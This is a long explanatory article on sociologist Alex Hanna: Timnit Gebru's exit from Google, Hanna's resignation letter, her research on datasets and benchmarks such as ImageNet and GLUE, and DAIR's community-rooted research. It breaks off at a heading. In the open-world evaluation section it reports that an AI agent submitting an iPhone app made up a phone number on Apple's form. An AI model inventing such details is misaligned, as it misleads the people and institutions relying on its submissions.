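# Alex Hanna's work as Director of Research at the Distributed AI Research Institute

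## From Google's Ethical AI team to DAIR

Alex Hanna is a sociologist and the Director of Research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a non-profit that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in December 2021. Hanna studies the data that AI systems depend on, and how companies and researchers deepen inequalities of race, gender and class by the way they gather and use it. She also publicly criticizes AI hype, meaning claims that exaggerate what AI does or will do in ways that benefit those who sell or fund it. She and the linguist Emily M. Bender host a podcast on the subject and wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*. Hanna came to DAIR from Google's Ethical AI team, about a year after the company had parted with both of the team's leaders.

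Hanna earned one degree in computer science and mathematics and another in sociology at Purdue University, then a master's and, in 2016, a doctorate in sociology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. She also studies social movements. According to *Alex Hanna*, a short biography from the National Education Policy Center, she works on anti-racist protest at universities in the United States and Canada. She was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto before she joined Google.

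Hanna's papers at Google were mostly about datasets and benchmarks, but the dispute that ended with her leaving was about large language models. A dataset is a collection of examples, often labeled by people, that developers use to train or test a machine-learning system. A benchmark is a fixed dataset, task and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems and report progress. A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

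### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images, formed a small ethical AI research group at Google in late 2017. Gebru joined as its co-lead in September 2018. The journalist Tom Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the two lobbied executives for permission to hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, which helps explain how someone with Hanna's background got a research job there. The team had about a dozen people.

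In September 2020 Gebru and Bender began a paper on the risks of large language models, with a graduate student of Bender's and four other members of Gebru's team, Mitchell among them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was a survey of earlier research, with no new experiments. The title compares a language model to a parrot, which repeats words without knowing what they imply. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized the draft's four main worries:

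- Training the models takes so much energy and money that they mostly benefit rich organizations, while climate change hits marginalized communities hardest.
- Text scraped from the web carries racist and sexist language, and there is too much of it for anyone to audit. It also underrepresents people with less access to the internet.
- The money and attention going into ever larger models come at the expense of research on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, or on systems that might understand language.
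- The output is fluent enough to fool people, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Google had a stake in all this, since its own language model, BERT, was by then helping to run its search engine.

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and had approval a day later, according to Vice. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. On 1 December, Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain,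 the lab that housed the team, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference. Kacholia replied the next evening, rejecting the terms and ending Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed. She cited the mailing-list message as conduct unfit for a manager.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave the company's version in a staff email, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google then chose the date without her. Vice reported that California law counts a worker as fired when she gives notice with a date and the employer ends the job at once. That rule doesn't quite fit, because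 Gebru had offered to work out a last day and had not named one. Still, "fired" seems the closer word, because she had asked to negotiate her exit and Google ended her job overnight.

Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper. He said the authors had shared it with one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Neither reason explains what happened very well. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of the kind of work Dean had in mind. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his own submissions only for sensitive material. The conference accepted the paper. Dean may have been right that one section needed more citations, but Simonite pointed out that such complaints normally lead to a revision. Simonite could not establish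 who had decided to block the paper, or why.

Hanna's part in this became public two weeks later, on 16 December, when she sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a list of demands on behalf of the Ethical AI team. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that the team wanted Kacholia removed from its reporting line, apologies from her and Dean, an offer of a more senior job for Gebru, and a public commitment to academic integrity. The researchers also insisted on being free to contest the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

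They got little of this. Mitchell had used a script to collect notes on alleged discrimination from her work email, and Google suspended her in January 2021. It fired her on 19 February for what it described as breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Google had meanwhile moved the remaining team under another vice-president, Marian Croak, and Dean said he was sorry the company had not handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity. Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, resigned in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*).

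### The resignation letter

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit from Google. Hanna's last day at Google was 2 February 2022, and she started at DAIR the next day. Some later accounts put the move in 2023, but the date on her letter shows it was 2022. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the same team, announced a move to DAIR on the same day and left at the end of the month. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group, reprinted both letters in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022).

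Hanna thanks her teammates and then writes, "I am quitting because I'm tired." Senior managers yelled at her and her colleagues when they pointed out the harm a product was doing to a marginalized group, she writes, and people with little interest in preventing such harm were promoted quickly. But she presents these grievances as things she could describe at length and won't. Her training in sociology taught her to see a personal problem as an instance of an institutional one. The choice also supports her argument. The team's demands of December 2020 had called for structural change but had also named two executives, and by 2022 Hanna no longer thought Google could solve the problem by moving them.

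Hanna calls the deeper problem the "racialized organization", a sociological term for an organization whose ordinary rules and routines reproduce racial inequality. She takes the term from the sociologists Melissa Wooten, Lucius Couloute and Victor Ray. *A Theory of Racialized Organizations* (Ray, 2019) sets out four tenets. Such organizations widen or narrow what members of different racial groups are able to do, make an unequal distribution of resources look legitimate, and treat whiteness as a credential. When their practice departs from their formal rules, it often does so along racial lines. All of this can happen without anyone being a bigot. *Why So Many Organizations Stay White* (Ray, 2019), written for managers, gives the example of hiring for "fit", which can favor people who resemble the existing white staff without anyone mentioning race. Hanna applies the idea to Google and its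 large competitors, and to research centers such as OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

The fourth tenet is hard to study, because the written rules don't show how practice departs from them, and outsiders can't see the practice. Hanna's solution comes from Sara Ahmed, a feminist scholar who interviewed students and academics about complaints they had made at their universities. In *Complaint as Feminist Pedagogy*, Ahmed (2021) argued that people who complain learn how an institution works, which she calls "institutional mechanics". A complaints procedure is a flow chart on paper, but one lecturer, who needed more time for her work after long-term sick leave, ended up pursuing four channels of complaint at once and repeating herself in each, because the people in them did not talk to one another. Another had to keep pushing her university to follow its own timetable, or it would have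 dropped her complaint on procedural grounds.

Hanna applies this to tech companies, where she counts as complaints both formal grievances to human resources and the informal ones that colleagues share. She argues that people who complain discover which standards managers apply strictly to marginalized staff but loosely to white men and upper-class or upper-caste Asian men. Complaining is thus a way to observe Ray's fourth tenet from the inside. Workers who listen to each other's complaints can also begin to organize, which is closer to her research on protest.

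Hanna writes that management at Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. She also writes that, at a meeting about the annual staff survey, an executive said the division had too few Black women to report even an estimate of their dissatisfaction without risking their anonymity. Hanna cites no document for either claim. If they are accurate, they clearly show exclusion in hiring. (*In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru*, an open letter in The Stanford Daily, put the Black share of Google's whole workforce at 3.7%.) They show much less about how Google treated the Black women it did hire, because the executive withheld the estimate of their dissatisfaction.

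Hanna's argument about the paper-approval process is stronger. Dean had said that reviewers included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists from across the company. Hanna, one of a handful of social scientists on staff, calls this claim "laughable". She adds that nearly half of the papers were approved within a day or less of their deadline. Vice, citing data from the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change, reported that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. By either account, Google enforced the two-week rule against Gebru even though it usually didn't enforce it.

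The figures do not show why, since they are not broken down by the author's race or the paper's subject. Simonite's reporting offers a rival explanation. An employee told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on large language models and removed its references to Google's own technology. Race and commercial interest may both have played a part in Gebru's case, but the letter does not contain enough information to separate them.

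That is roughly all a resignation letter can do. Hanna was well placed to describe what she saw and suggest what to look for, but her letter cannot supply rates or comparison groups, and she had every reason to be angry. In places she also claims more than the record supports. She writes that Google "illegally" fired earlier organizers, but Fortune (2020) had reported only that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such cases, accused the company of doing so. By contrast, *Reproducing inequality in a formally anti-racist organization* (2022) applied Ray's theory to the earnings, job quality and advancement of clergy in the United Methodist Church, and found that managers' practice departed from a formal ban on considering race in appointments. A similar study of Google would need the company's internal pay, promotion and review records.

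Sociologists also disagree about the theory. *Hallowed Institutional Categories, Race, and Organizations*, which draws on eleven months of fieldwork at a farmers market, accepts that race is built into organizations but objects to Ray's emphasis on racial ideas shared across a whole society. It proposes looking instead for the particular distinctions that confer legitimacy in a given field. At Google, one such distinction might be between research that "meets the bar" and research that doesn't, which was at issue in the Parrots dispute. Hanna's letter contains material for such an analysis, though she does not attempt one.

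Hanna gives even less support for the link between a company's workplace and its products. She writes that tech companies maintain white supremacy in both. On the podcast The Good Robot, she suggested that technology probably takes on the biases of the organization that makes it more than those of individual engineers. That is plausible, but in the letter she only recommends that others investigate it.

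Google did not publicly address any of this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022), a spokesperson thanked Hanna and Baker for their contributions and said the company was expanding its work on responsible AI. In May 2021, Croak had announced a plan to double the AI ethics staff to 200. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) followed up on that plan. Croak told the reporter that the teams were still growing, but the company gave no headcount, budget or timeline, and declined to say whether it had changed the review process for papers. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" and called paper review arbitrary, with the outcome depending heavily on the reviewer. But Tulsee Doshi, a product head in the reorganized division, said that uniting the teams had given them clearer leadership,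 and the engineer Blake Lemoine thought Google was heading in the right direction. Hanna had left months earlier, so her claim about the headcount isn't decisive, but Google could have settled the question by giving a figure. Baker thought the headcount was irrelevant because Google could still fire the whole team at any time.

### DAIR in early 2022

DAIR was two months old and tiny when Hanna joined. It was not yet a separate legal entity and ran as a project of a non-profit, Code for Science and Society (CS&S). The non-profit's announcement, *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*, named Gebru as executive director, Safiya Noble and Ciira wa Maina as academic advisers, and one research fellow, Raesetje Sefala, who was using satellite images to study segregation in South Africa. Two people joining from Google in a month considerably expanded the group.

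DAIR started with $3.7 million in funding. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) credited the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, and SiliconANGLE (2021) also listed the Rockefeller Foundation. Rockefeller's share appears to have been small, since The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000. The launch statement described DAIR's purpose as research that people do from within their own communities, independently of large technology companies.

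As head of research, Hanna wanted to start from technology that works for people. Much AI research, she said in IEEE Spectrum's *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement* (2022), is AI for its own sake. In AlgorithmWatch's *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022), she said that DAIR would begin by including affected communities in the research itself, and that they should have much more say over where and when anyone deploys these systems. She thought this was impossible at a large company because Google, Microsoft and Facebook pay for research that suits their business models, and funding guides which problems people work on. The same reasoning applies to foundations, which supplied DAIR's starting money. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) reported that Gebru planned to bring in some income from consulting on AI ethics. That income would have made the institute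 a little less dependent on foundations.

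## How datasets and benchmarks shape machine learning

Some months before the Parrots dispute, Hanna and her teammate Emily Denton led a workshop paper, *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020), that laid out a research agenda for studying machine-learning data. Researchers who worried about unfair AI were mostly checking what datasets contained, and finding that white, male and Western people dominated them. *Bringing the People Back In* instead asked who had made the datasets, why, and how other researchers had come to take them for granted. Denton and Hanna's team called this a genealogy of data, after the philosopher Michel Foucault's method of tracing the history of practices that now seem natural.

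### Data as infrastructure

Denton and colleagues treat datasets as infrastructure, a foundation for other work that users stop noticing as long as it functions. They describe four ways datasets play this role. Most directly, a dataset limits what a system can learn from it. If every face in a collection is labeled "male" or "female", anyone who trains a system on it accepts someone else's decision about how to classify gender. A dataset can also become the field's yardstick, so that researchers treat a higher score on it as progress. It can then come to represent the whole problem, much as the fruit fly became a standard laboratory animal because it was easy to get and handle. Finally, methods built on public datasets end up in commercial products because researchers move between universities and companies. Companies' own datasets are much larger, but researchers seldom ask whether they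 also differ in kind.

People make many judgment calls when they build a dataset, such as what to collect and which categories to use. Once other researchers adopt it, they forget those choices and treat the dataset as a neutral scientific object, partly because textbooks say little about data and some papers introduce datasets without explaining how their makers built them. In a separate study of computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, Smits and Wevers (2021) similarly argued that datasets get their influence by obscuring their creators' choices and the long hours that crowd workers put in. Only people whom a dataset's categories suit can overlook them; a transgender person whom a face-analysis system misclassifies will notice them at once.

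The genealogy had four questions to answer:

- How do the people who build datasets describe and justify their decisions?
- What is the history of particular benchmark datasets, and what circumstances shaped them?
- How do some benchmarks become authoritative, and how does that affect research?
- What do people in laboratories do, day to day, when they collect, select and label data?

To answer the last question, the group planned to observe computer science laboratories in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal, because the negotiations behind a dataset often leave no written record. Its publications over the next year and a half mostly dealt with the other three questions.

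Denton and colleagues also wanted to move the debate beyond the popular remedy of adding more people from under-represented groups to the data. They object that companies often collect such data in exploitative ways, and that these groups may already live under heavy surveillance, which a more complete dataset can make easier. Adding people also leaves the system's categories and purpose unchanged. These are good reasons to think better representation is not enough, but they don't show that it is useless. A system that can't recognize some people's faces may well need more pictures of such people, whatever else is wrong with it, and an auditor needs a varied test set to find out whom it fails.

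### The history of ImageNet

The group's main historical case is ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. In *Lines of Sight* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues call it the most important benchmark in computer vision and perhaps in AI as a whole.

When the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li joined Princeton in 2007, researchers still wrote most of the pattern-recognition parts of a vision system by hand. A linguist there, Christiane Fellbaum, introduced her to WordNet, a database from the 1980s that arranges English words in a tree, with "chair" under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Fellbaum's team had tried to attach a picture to each word but gave up. Li started her own version under the same name, although senior colleagues advised against it and she didn't get the federal grants she applied for. She and her students entered WordNet's nouns into search engines and downloaded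 the results, along with pictures from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, using technical tricks to get past the sites' barriers to bulk copying. They then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its word. The first version took two and a half years to produce and had fourteen million images in twenty thousand categories.

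Few people took an interest in ImageNet when it came out in 2009, so Li's group started an annual competition in 2010 to attract users. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won it by a huge margin with AlexNet, a neural network. Neural networks are programs made of layers of simple units that learn from examples which patterns matter, so nobody has to write code for features such as the shape of a cat's ears. They had long been out of fashion, but AlexNet made them the dominant method. Because neural networks become more accurate with more data, companies began to gather as much of it as they could.

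ImageNet also took slurs from WordNet and used them as labels for photographs of people. The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen built a website, ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could see how a model trained on ImageNet data would label them. It labelled a Guardian journalist with an ethnic slur. ImageNet's creators removed such labels, but Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane then found WordNet's categories in several other well-known datasets, and MIT withdrew one of these, Tiny Images. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that problems remained in the updated ImageNet.

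This history is good evidence that ImageNet's contents could have been different. Li's team took its categories from a project built for another purpose in another field, because she happened to meet Fellbaum. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which Hanna co-wrote, cites measurements that also support this. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China. Another group found that Hindi search terms would have produced very different pictures, even for an everyday word like "spice".

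The essay is less convincing about the field as a whole. Hanna and colleagues write that AI's reliance on massive data is accidental and that the field could have developed in many other ways. Yet they also say that neural networks improve with more data, which would have been true whichever database Li had come across. They open with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018, and say her death makes clear that benchmarks can mislead. Federal investigators found that the car's software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, which is a design fault. A test set with few jaywalkers could have hidden that fault, but Hanna and colleagues give no evidence that this happened at Uber.

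### What dataset builders value, and what everyone else uses

A single history can't show how typical ImageNet is. Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, read 114 publications about 113 computer-vision datasets, coded them on 95 variables, and looked for broader themes in how the authors explained their work. They found that four values dominated, each at the expense of another:

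| Authors favored | At the expense of | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Quick, cheap collection matters more than attention to the people involved |
| Universality | Context | A dataset should cover the visual world, not one place or use |
| Impartiality | Positionality | Authors present labels as facts and don't discuss how their own standpoint shaped them |
| Work on models | Work on data | The dataset is a means to a better algorithm |

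The study's evidence is what authors chose to write. Authors who didn't describe how they treated the people who labeled their images may have treated them badly, or may have run out of space. The study is therefore much better evidence of what researchers in the field expect to read in a paper than of what happened in the laboratory.

The sociologist Bernard Koch led a larger, quantitative study with Denton, Hanna and Jacob Foster, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). It used Papers With Code, an online catalog of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. Its main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and 2,063 datasets. The study won a best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022).

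Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets, and $x_i$ is the number of times papers use dataset $i$, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j}x_j}$$

They multiplied this by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means papers on the task use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. A task with four datasets would get that score if one accounted for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, the researchers estimated that the score had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction depended on the model's setup.

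They also found that most papers on most tasks used datasets made for a different task. Researchers made ImageNet for recognizing objects, for example, and others later used it to test image generators. Such reuse was a main topic of *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a literature survey that Hanna wrote with Amandalynne Paullada, Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and Denton. Its main conclusion was that the field needed a more cautious and thorough understanding of its data, including what happens when people use a dataset outside its original context.

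In *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, a later summary of the study, Koch (2023) reported that twelve institutions had produced the datasets behind more than half of all uses, and that the Gini coefficient across institutions was above 0.80. The study credits each dataset to its last author's institution, which oversimplifies joint projects but is unlikely to explain such high concentration.

The rise in concentration within tasks is harder to interpret. A Gini score goes up when researchers publish niche datasets that hardly anyone else adopts, even if the popular ones keep the same users. Koch and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers on a task but not for the number of datasets, so some of the increase could come from a growing number of little-used datasets. The figures also cover 2015 to 2020, when researchers usually built a separate system for each task. They measure how much researchers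 agree on which datasets to use, but not how good those datasets are.

### The case against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues took up that question. Their paper's title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary (one is only for carrots), and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They think that benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" likewise present an arbitrary, limited collection as if it covered everything.

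Their argument depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Getting the same score every time doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. This is fairly simple to check for narrow tasks. In the 1980s, IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained on the same public data, and a referee scored their systems. Anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job the system would have to do. "Language understanding" isn't a specific job like these, so there is nothing definite to compare the test with.

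A test of general ability would therefore need some other justification, such as a theory of which skills make up the ability and a systematic choice of items for each. Raji and colleagues find that benchmark builders instead assembled whatever was at hand. They also argue that a larger collection would not help, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular time and place, while a general ability is supposed to hold in situations that nobody has listed.

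GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, is one of their two main examples. Its creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions and received 30. They dropped those that had licensing problems or awkward formats, or that existing systems already did too well on, which left eight or nine tasks. Every task was in English and required a system to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences, for instance by deciding whether one paraphrased the other. None covered pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. GLUE also mixed knowledge of language, which carries over from one subject to another, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit.

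Summary scores are also a problem because an average means very little when tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires at least 99%. Companies nevertheless advertised such scores. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this a milestone "toward general AI".

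"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" recommends reserving benchmarks for specific tasks with a known use. For studying broader abilities, it suggests sets of test items that each probe one skill, and audits that look for harm to particular groups. It also recommends that researchers analyze a system's errors, remove its components one at a time to see what each contributes, and report the resources it uses, such as energy.

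The argument is weakest where it emphasizes that tests are finite. Every school exam is finite, and pollsters question a thousand people to draw conclusions about millions. Pollsters can do this because they know which population they want to describe and can sample from it systematically. No one has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, and GLUE's creators didn't sample from one. The argument therefore rests mainly on the complaint that benchmark tasks are chosen haphazardly, which is a strong complaint. But even a haphazard test can be informative if its scores predict how systems do on other tasks. Raji and colleagues, who were writing a position paper, did not test whether benchmark scores do this, so they go too far when they say that such benchmarks "cannot possibly capture anything representative" of general ability.

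The two benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticize, ImageNet and GLUE, have a fairly good record. AlexNet first proved itself on ImageNet, and its methods then spread through computer vision and beyond. Raji and colleagues note that researchers first showed convincingly how good BERT was on GLUE, and Google later used BERT in search. These gains were real, but they are also the cases everyone remembers, and a benchmark can make the methods that win on it look better by drawing effort away from the alternatives. Raji and colleagues point out that AI researchers in the 1960s concentrated so heavily on chess that they neglected approaches that were less useful for winning at it.

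Koch and colleagues describe other benefits of shared tests before presenting their criticisms. A rich institution can pay for a dataset once and everyone else can use it. Researchers can compare two methods quickly, without waiting for peer review or a theory that explains the results. The case against GLUE as a measure of understanding doesn't remove these advantages, but it does make a high score a poor basis for claims about what a system understands, though still a reason to study the system more closely.

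### Open-world evaluation

By 2026 evaluators had a more pressing reason to worry about construct validity, because AI systems were saturating benchmarks faster than researchers could replace them. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) cite Raji and colleagues on construct validity and add a point the earlier researchers had largely missed, that a poor test can understate a system's abilities as well as overstate them.

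Benchmark scores come out too high when test questions leak into the training data, or when developers train systems on very similar problems. Any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Scores come out too low when a system could do the work but gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, or when the evaluator can't afford to run it for long enough. One experiment in which AI agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000, and no one is going to repeat that hundreds of times to get an average.

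Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations." In these, evaluators give an AI agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, usually outside a sealed test environment. They help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, then study the full log of what it did.

In their first trial, they asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than in the programming. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000.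 Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

The run would have passed a benchmark. But according to the logs, the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked for help at another point in the same run. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so even a real-world test of success can be a crude measure of quality.

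This is close to the detailed study of behavior that Raji and colleagues had asked for, but it gives up much of what makes benchmarks useful. Other researchers can't repeat the run exactly, and one success shows that an agent can do a task but not how often it would. Two agents can't be ranked on a single attempt each, since luck may matter more than ability. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and say that benchmarks remain highly useful. Their first recommendation is that evaluators state which ability they are measuring and what a success would prove, and GLUE's creators would have had trouble doing either.

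## The research program at DAIR

Hanna's papers on datasets mostly criticized how other people did research, but at DAIR she and her colleagues had to work out how to do their own. DAIR calls its approach community-rooted research, meaning that the people a technology affects help decide what researchers ask about it and what happens to the findings. In a December 2023 letter on DAIR's website, Gebru wrote that one of the institute's first jobs was to clarify this philosophy.

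### Seven principles

The fullest version is *Towards truly community-centered research*, an illustrated DAIR booklet by Dylan Baker. Baker counts as research many things that universities don't, such as workers keeping a record of overtime violations. Baker writes that academics often "parachute" into a community, take what people there know and collect the credit. The seven principles are meant to avoid this.

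| Principle | What it asks of a project |
|---|---|
| Community | People with firsthand experience of a technology's harms should drive the research. Who sees the team as outsiders, and whom can it not reach? |
| Trust and time | Relationships should last longer than one publication. Does the schedule leave room for them, and can the community use the findings? |
| Knowledge production | Research can happen in an organizer's living room as well as in a laboratory. Whose expertise does the team trust, and whom does it cite? |
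| Redistribution | Taking part in research is work. Do community collaborators get the same money, credit and opportunities as the researchers? |
| Accountability | Feedback from collaborators, peers and mentors should change the work. To whom does the team answer? |
| Interrogating power | Researchers should study decision-makers and tech elites. Whose power does the project question, and whose does it legitimize? |
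| Imagination | Researchers should picture futures that seem impossible now. What are they assuming about the future? |

The last principle has its own series of short speculative pieces, Possible Futures. In one, on DAIR's blog, the mother of a missing Eritrean woman mails in a cheek swab and learns within weeks what happened to her daughter.

Baker suggests finding research partners by asking whether both sides already study the same thing in different ways, worry about the same problems and have complementary skills. In practice, many of DAIR's topics seem to come from the experience of the people it chooses. Adrienne Williams delivered packages for Amazon before she studied how it pays drivers. Krystal Kauffman did small tasks on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that ImageNet's builders used, and now leads Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for workers there. Asmelash Teka Hadgu co-founded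 Lesan, a startup that translates to and from Amharic and Tigrinya. DAIR encourages its researchers to stay where they live, and by the end of 2023 they were in 14 countries.

This gives DAIR contacts and knowledge that an outsider would need years to acquire. But a community with nobody at the institute is less likely to have its questions asked.

### "Against Scale"

Hanna had worked out part of the reasoning while she was still at Google. In *Against Scale* (2020), she and Tina Park, then an independent researcher, criticized what they called scale thinking, the assumption that a good solution is one that can grow without changing. They divided it into three beliefs: that growth is morally good because it serves more people with less waste, that designers have to measure things to achieve growth, and that a system grows when its designers identify a few core elements and keep them fixed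 while everything else expands.

In their view, scale thinking requires people to be interchangeable. They compare this to a shipping container, which fits any ship because all containers are alike. A company that grows this way needs standard workers and standard users, and it fails the users who differ. One of their examples, from Safiya Noble's work, is the owner of a Black hair salon in a college town who found that her business wasn't listed on Yelp. Getting it listed took a lot of effort, and her customers were reluctant to "check in" on the app because they already felt watched.

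Hanna and Park's alternative is mutual aid, in which people meet each other's needs while also trying to change who controls resources. Bed-Stuy Strong, a Brooklyn network, delivered food and money during the pandemic in 2020. Its volunteer programmers looked for software that would show how recipients differed, such as whether they were elderly or lived with children, so that volunteers could adapt the help. Someone who donated one week might need groceries the next. Hanna and Park suggest asking whether any system for working together centralizes power, whether it treats people's contributions as interchangeable, and whether its forms of participation mobilize people.

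Their evidence about Bed-Stuy Strong is what volunteers told reporters, which shows what the network intended but not whether it fed people better than a more standardized service would have. They also praise the Black Panthers' free breakfasts for children, but this example is a problem for their argument because, as they note, the program gave the federal government a model for a national one. They would fairly say that mutual aid also shifts power, which a government program need not do, but the idea reached children all over the country by scaling up.

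Gebru drew on the paper in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interview with her and Hanna in Communications of the ACM. As she read it, even someone who wants large-scale change should first do something meaningful in one setting, and it will then "reverberate". She said that machine-learning researchers start by asking whether a method generalizes and end up with something that doesn't work well for anybody. Hanna said that DAIR's end goal was some improvement for a particular population.

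Gebru's version is milder than the paper's, since Hanna and Park say that mutual aid networks are not meant to scale at all. It is also more persuasive, and the Panthers' breakfasts fit it well. But the claim that general methods work for nobody is too strong. Many people get good results from general search and translation systems, though speakers of less common languages often don't.

Lesan is better evidence for working in one setting. Gebru wrote in 2023 that organizations like it outperform the all-purpose models of big technology companies, though she gave no figures. General models have improved so much since then that the comparison would have to be repeated. Even if Lesan did worse, Gebru could still argue, as she does, that the speakers of a language should be the main people to profit from technology for it, and that large companies have trained models on those speakers' data without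 consent or payment.

### Land, data work and wages

Other people at DAIR lead most of the projects that put this into practice. Raesetje Sefala's satellite study of South Africa is about spatial apartheid, the segregation that the former government built into the country's towns. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) reported an early finding that most vacant land in a densely populated poor region became wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, one of DAIR's funders, says in *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* that the data also show where vacant land in underserved areas could be used for housing. Sefala's main innovation was a way of building the dataset, and Gebru said such work is very hard to publish in machine learning. This fits Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton's finding that computer vision authors valued work on models over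 work on data.

Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, leads the Data Workers' Inquiry. Data workers, who are paid to collect, label, check or moderate the data AI depends on, investigate their own workplaces as part of the project. Miceli had earlier studied annotators in Argentina and Bulgaria. Hanna told Communications of the ACM that the Bulgarian annotators were Syrian refugees who worked from English instructions, although most of them spoke Levantine Arabic. She said companies see such work only in terms of data quality. An engineer who found bad labels might well blame the annotators when the instructions were at fault.

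Williams leads the research on wage theft at Amazon. DAIR alleges that surveillance and algorithmic management let companies like Amazon take wages from workers and avoid responsibility for it. Williams won a separate fellowship, from Just Tech, to study this.

DAIR's website lists fifteen items under Hanna's name, including the wage-theft and data-worker research, but it doesn't distinguish the projects she led from those she contributed to. The staff biographies give a little more detail, naming Hanna and Williams as joint supervisors of a student research assistant and describing Sefala's and Miceli's research as their own. As Director of Research, Hanna presumably has some influence over all of this research. The work most clearly hers is "Against Scale", the protest research and her part in the Luddite Lab.

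### The Luddite Lab

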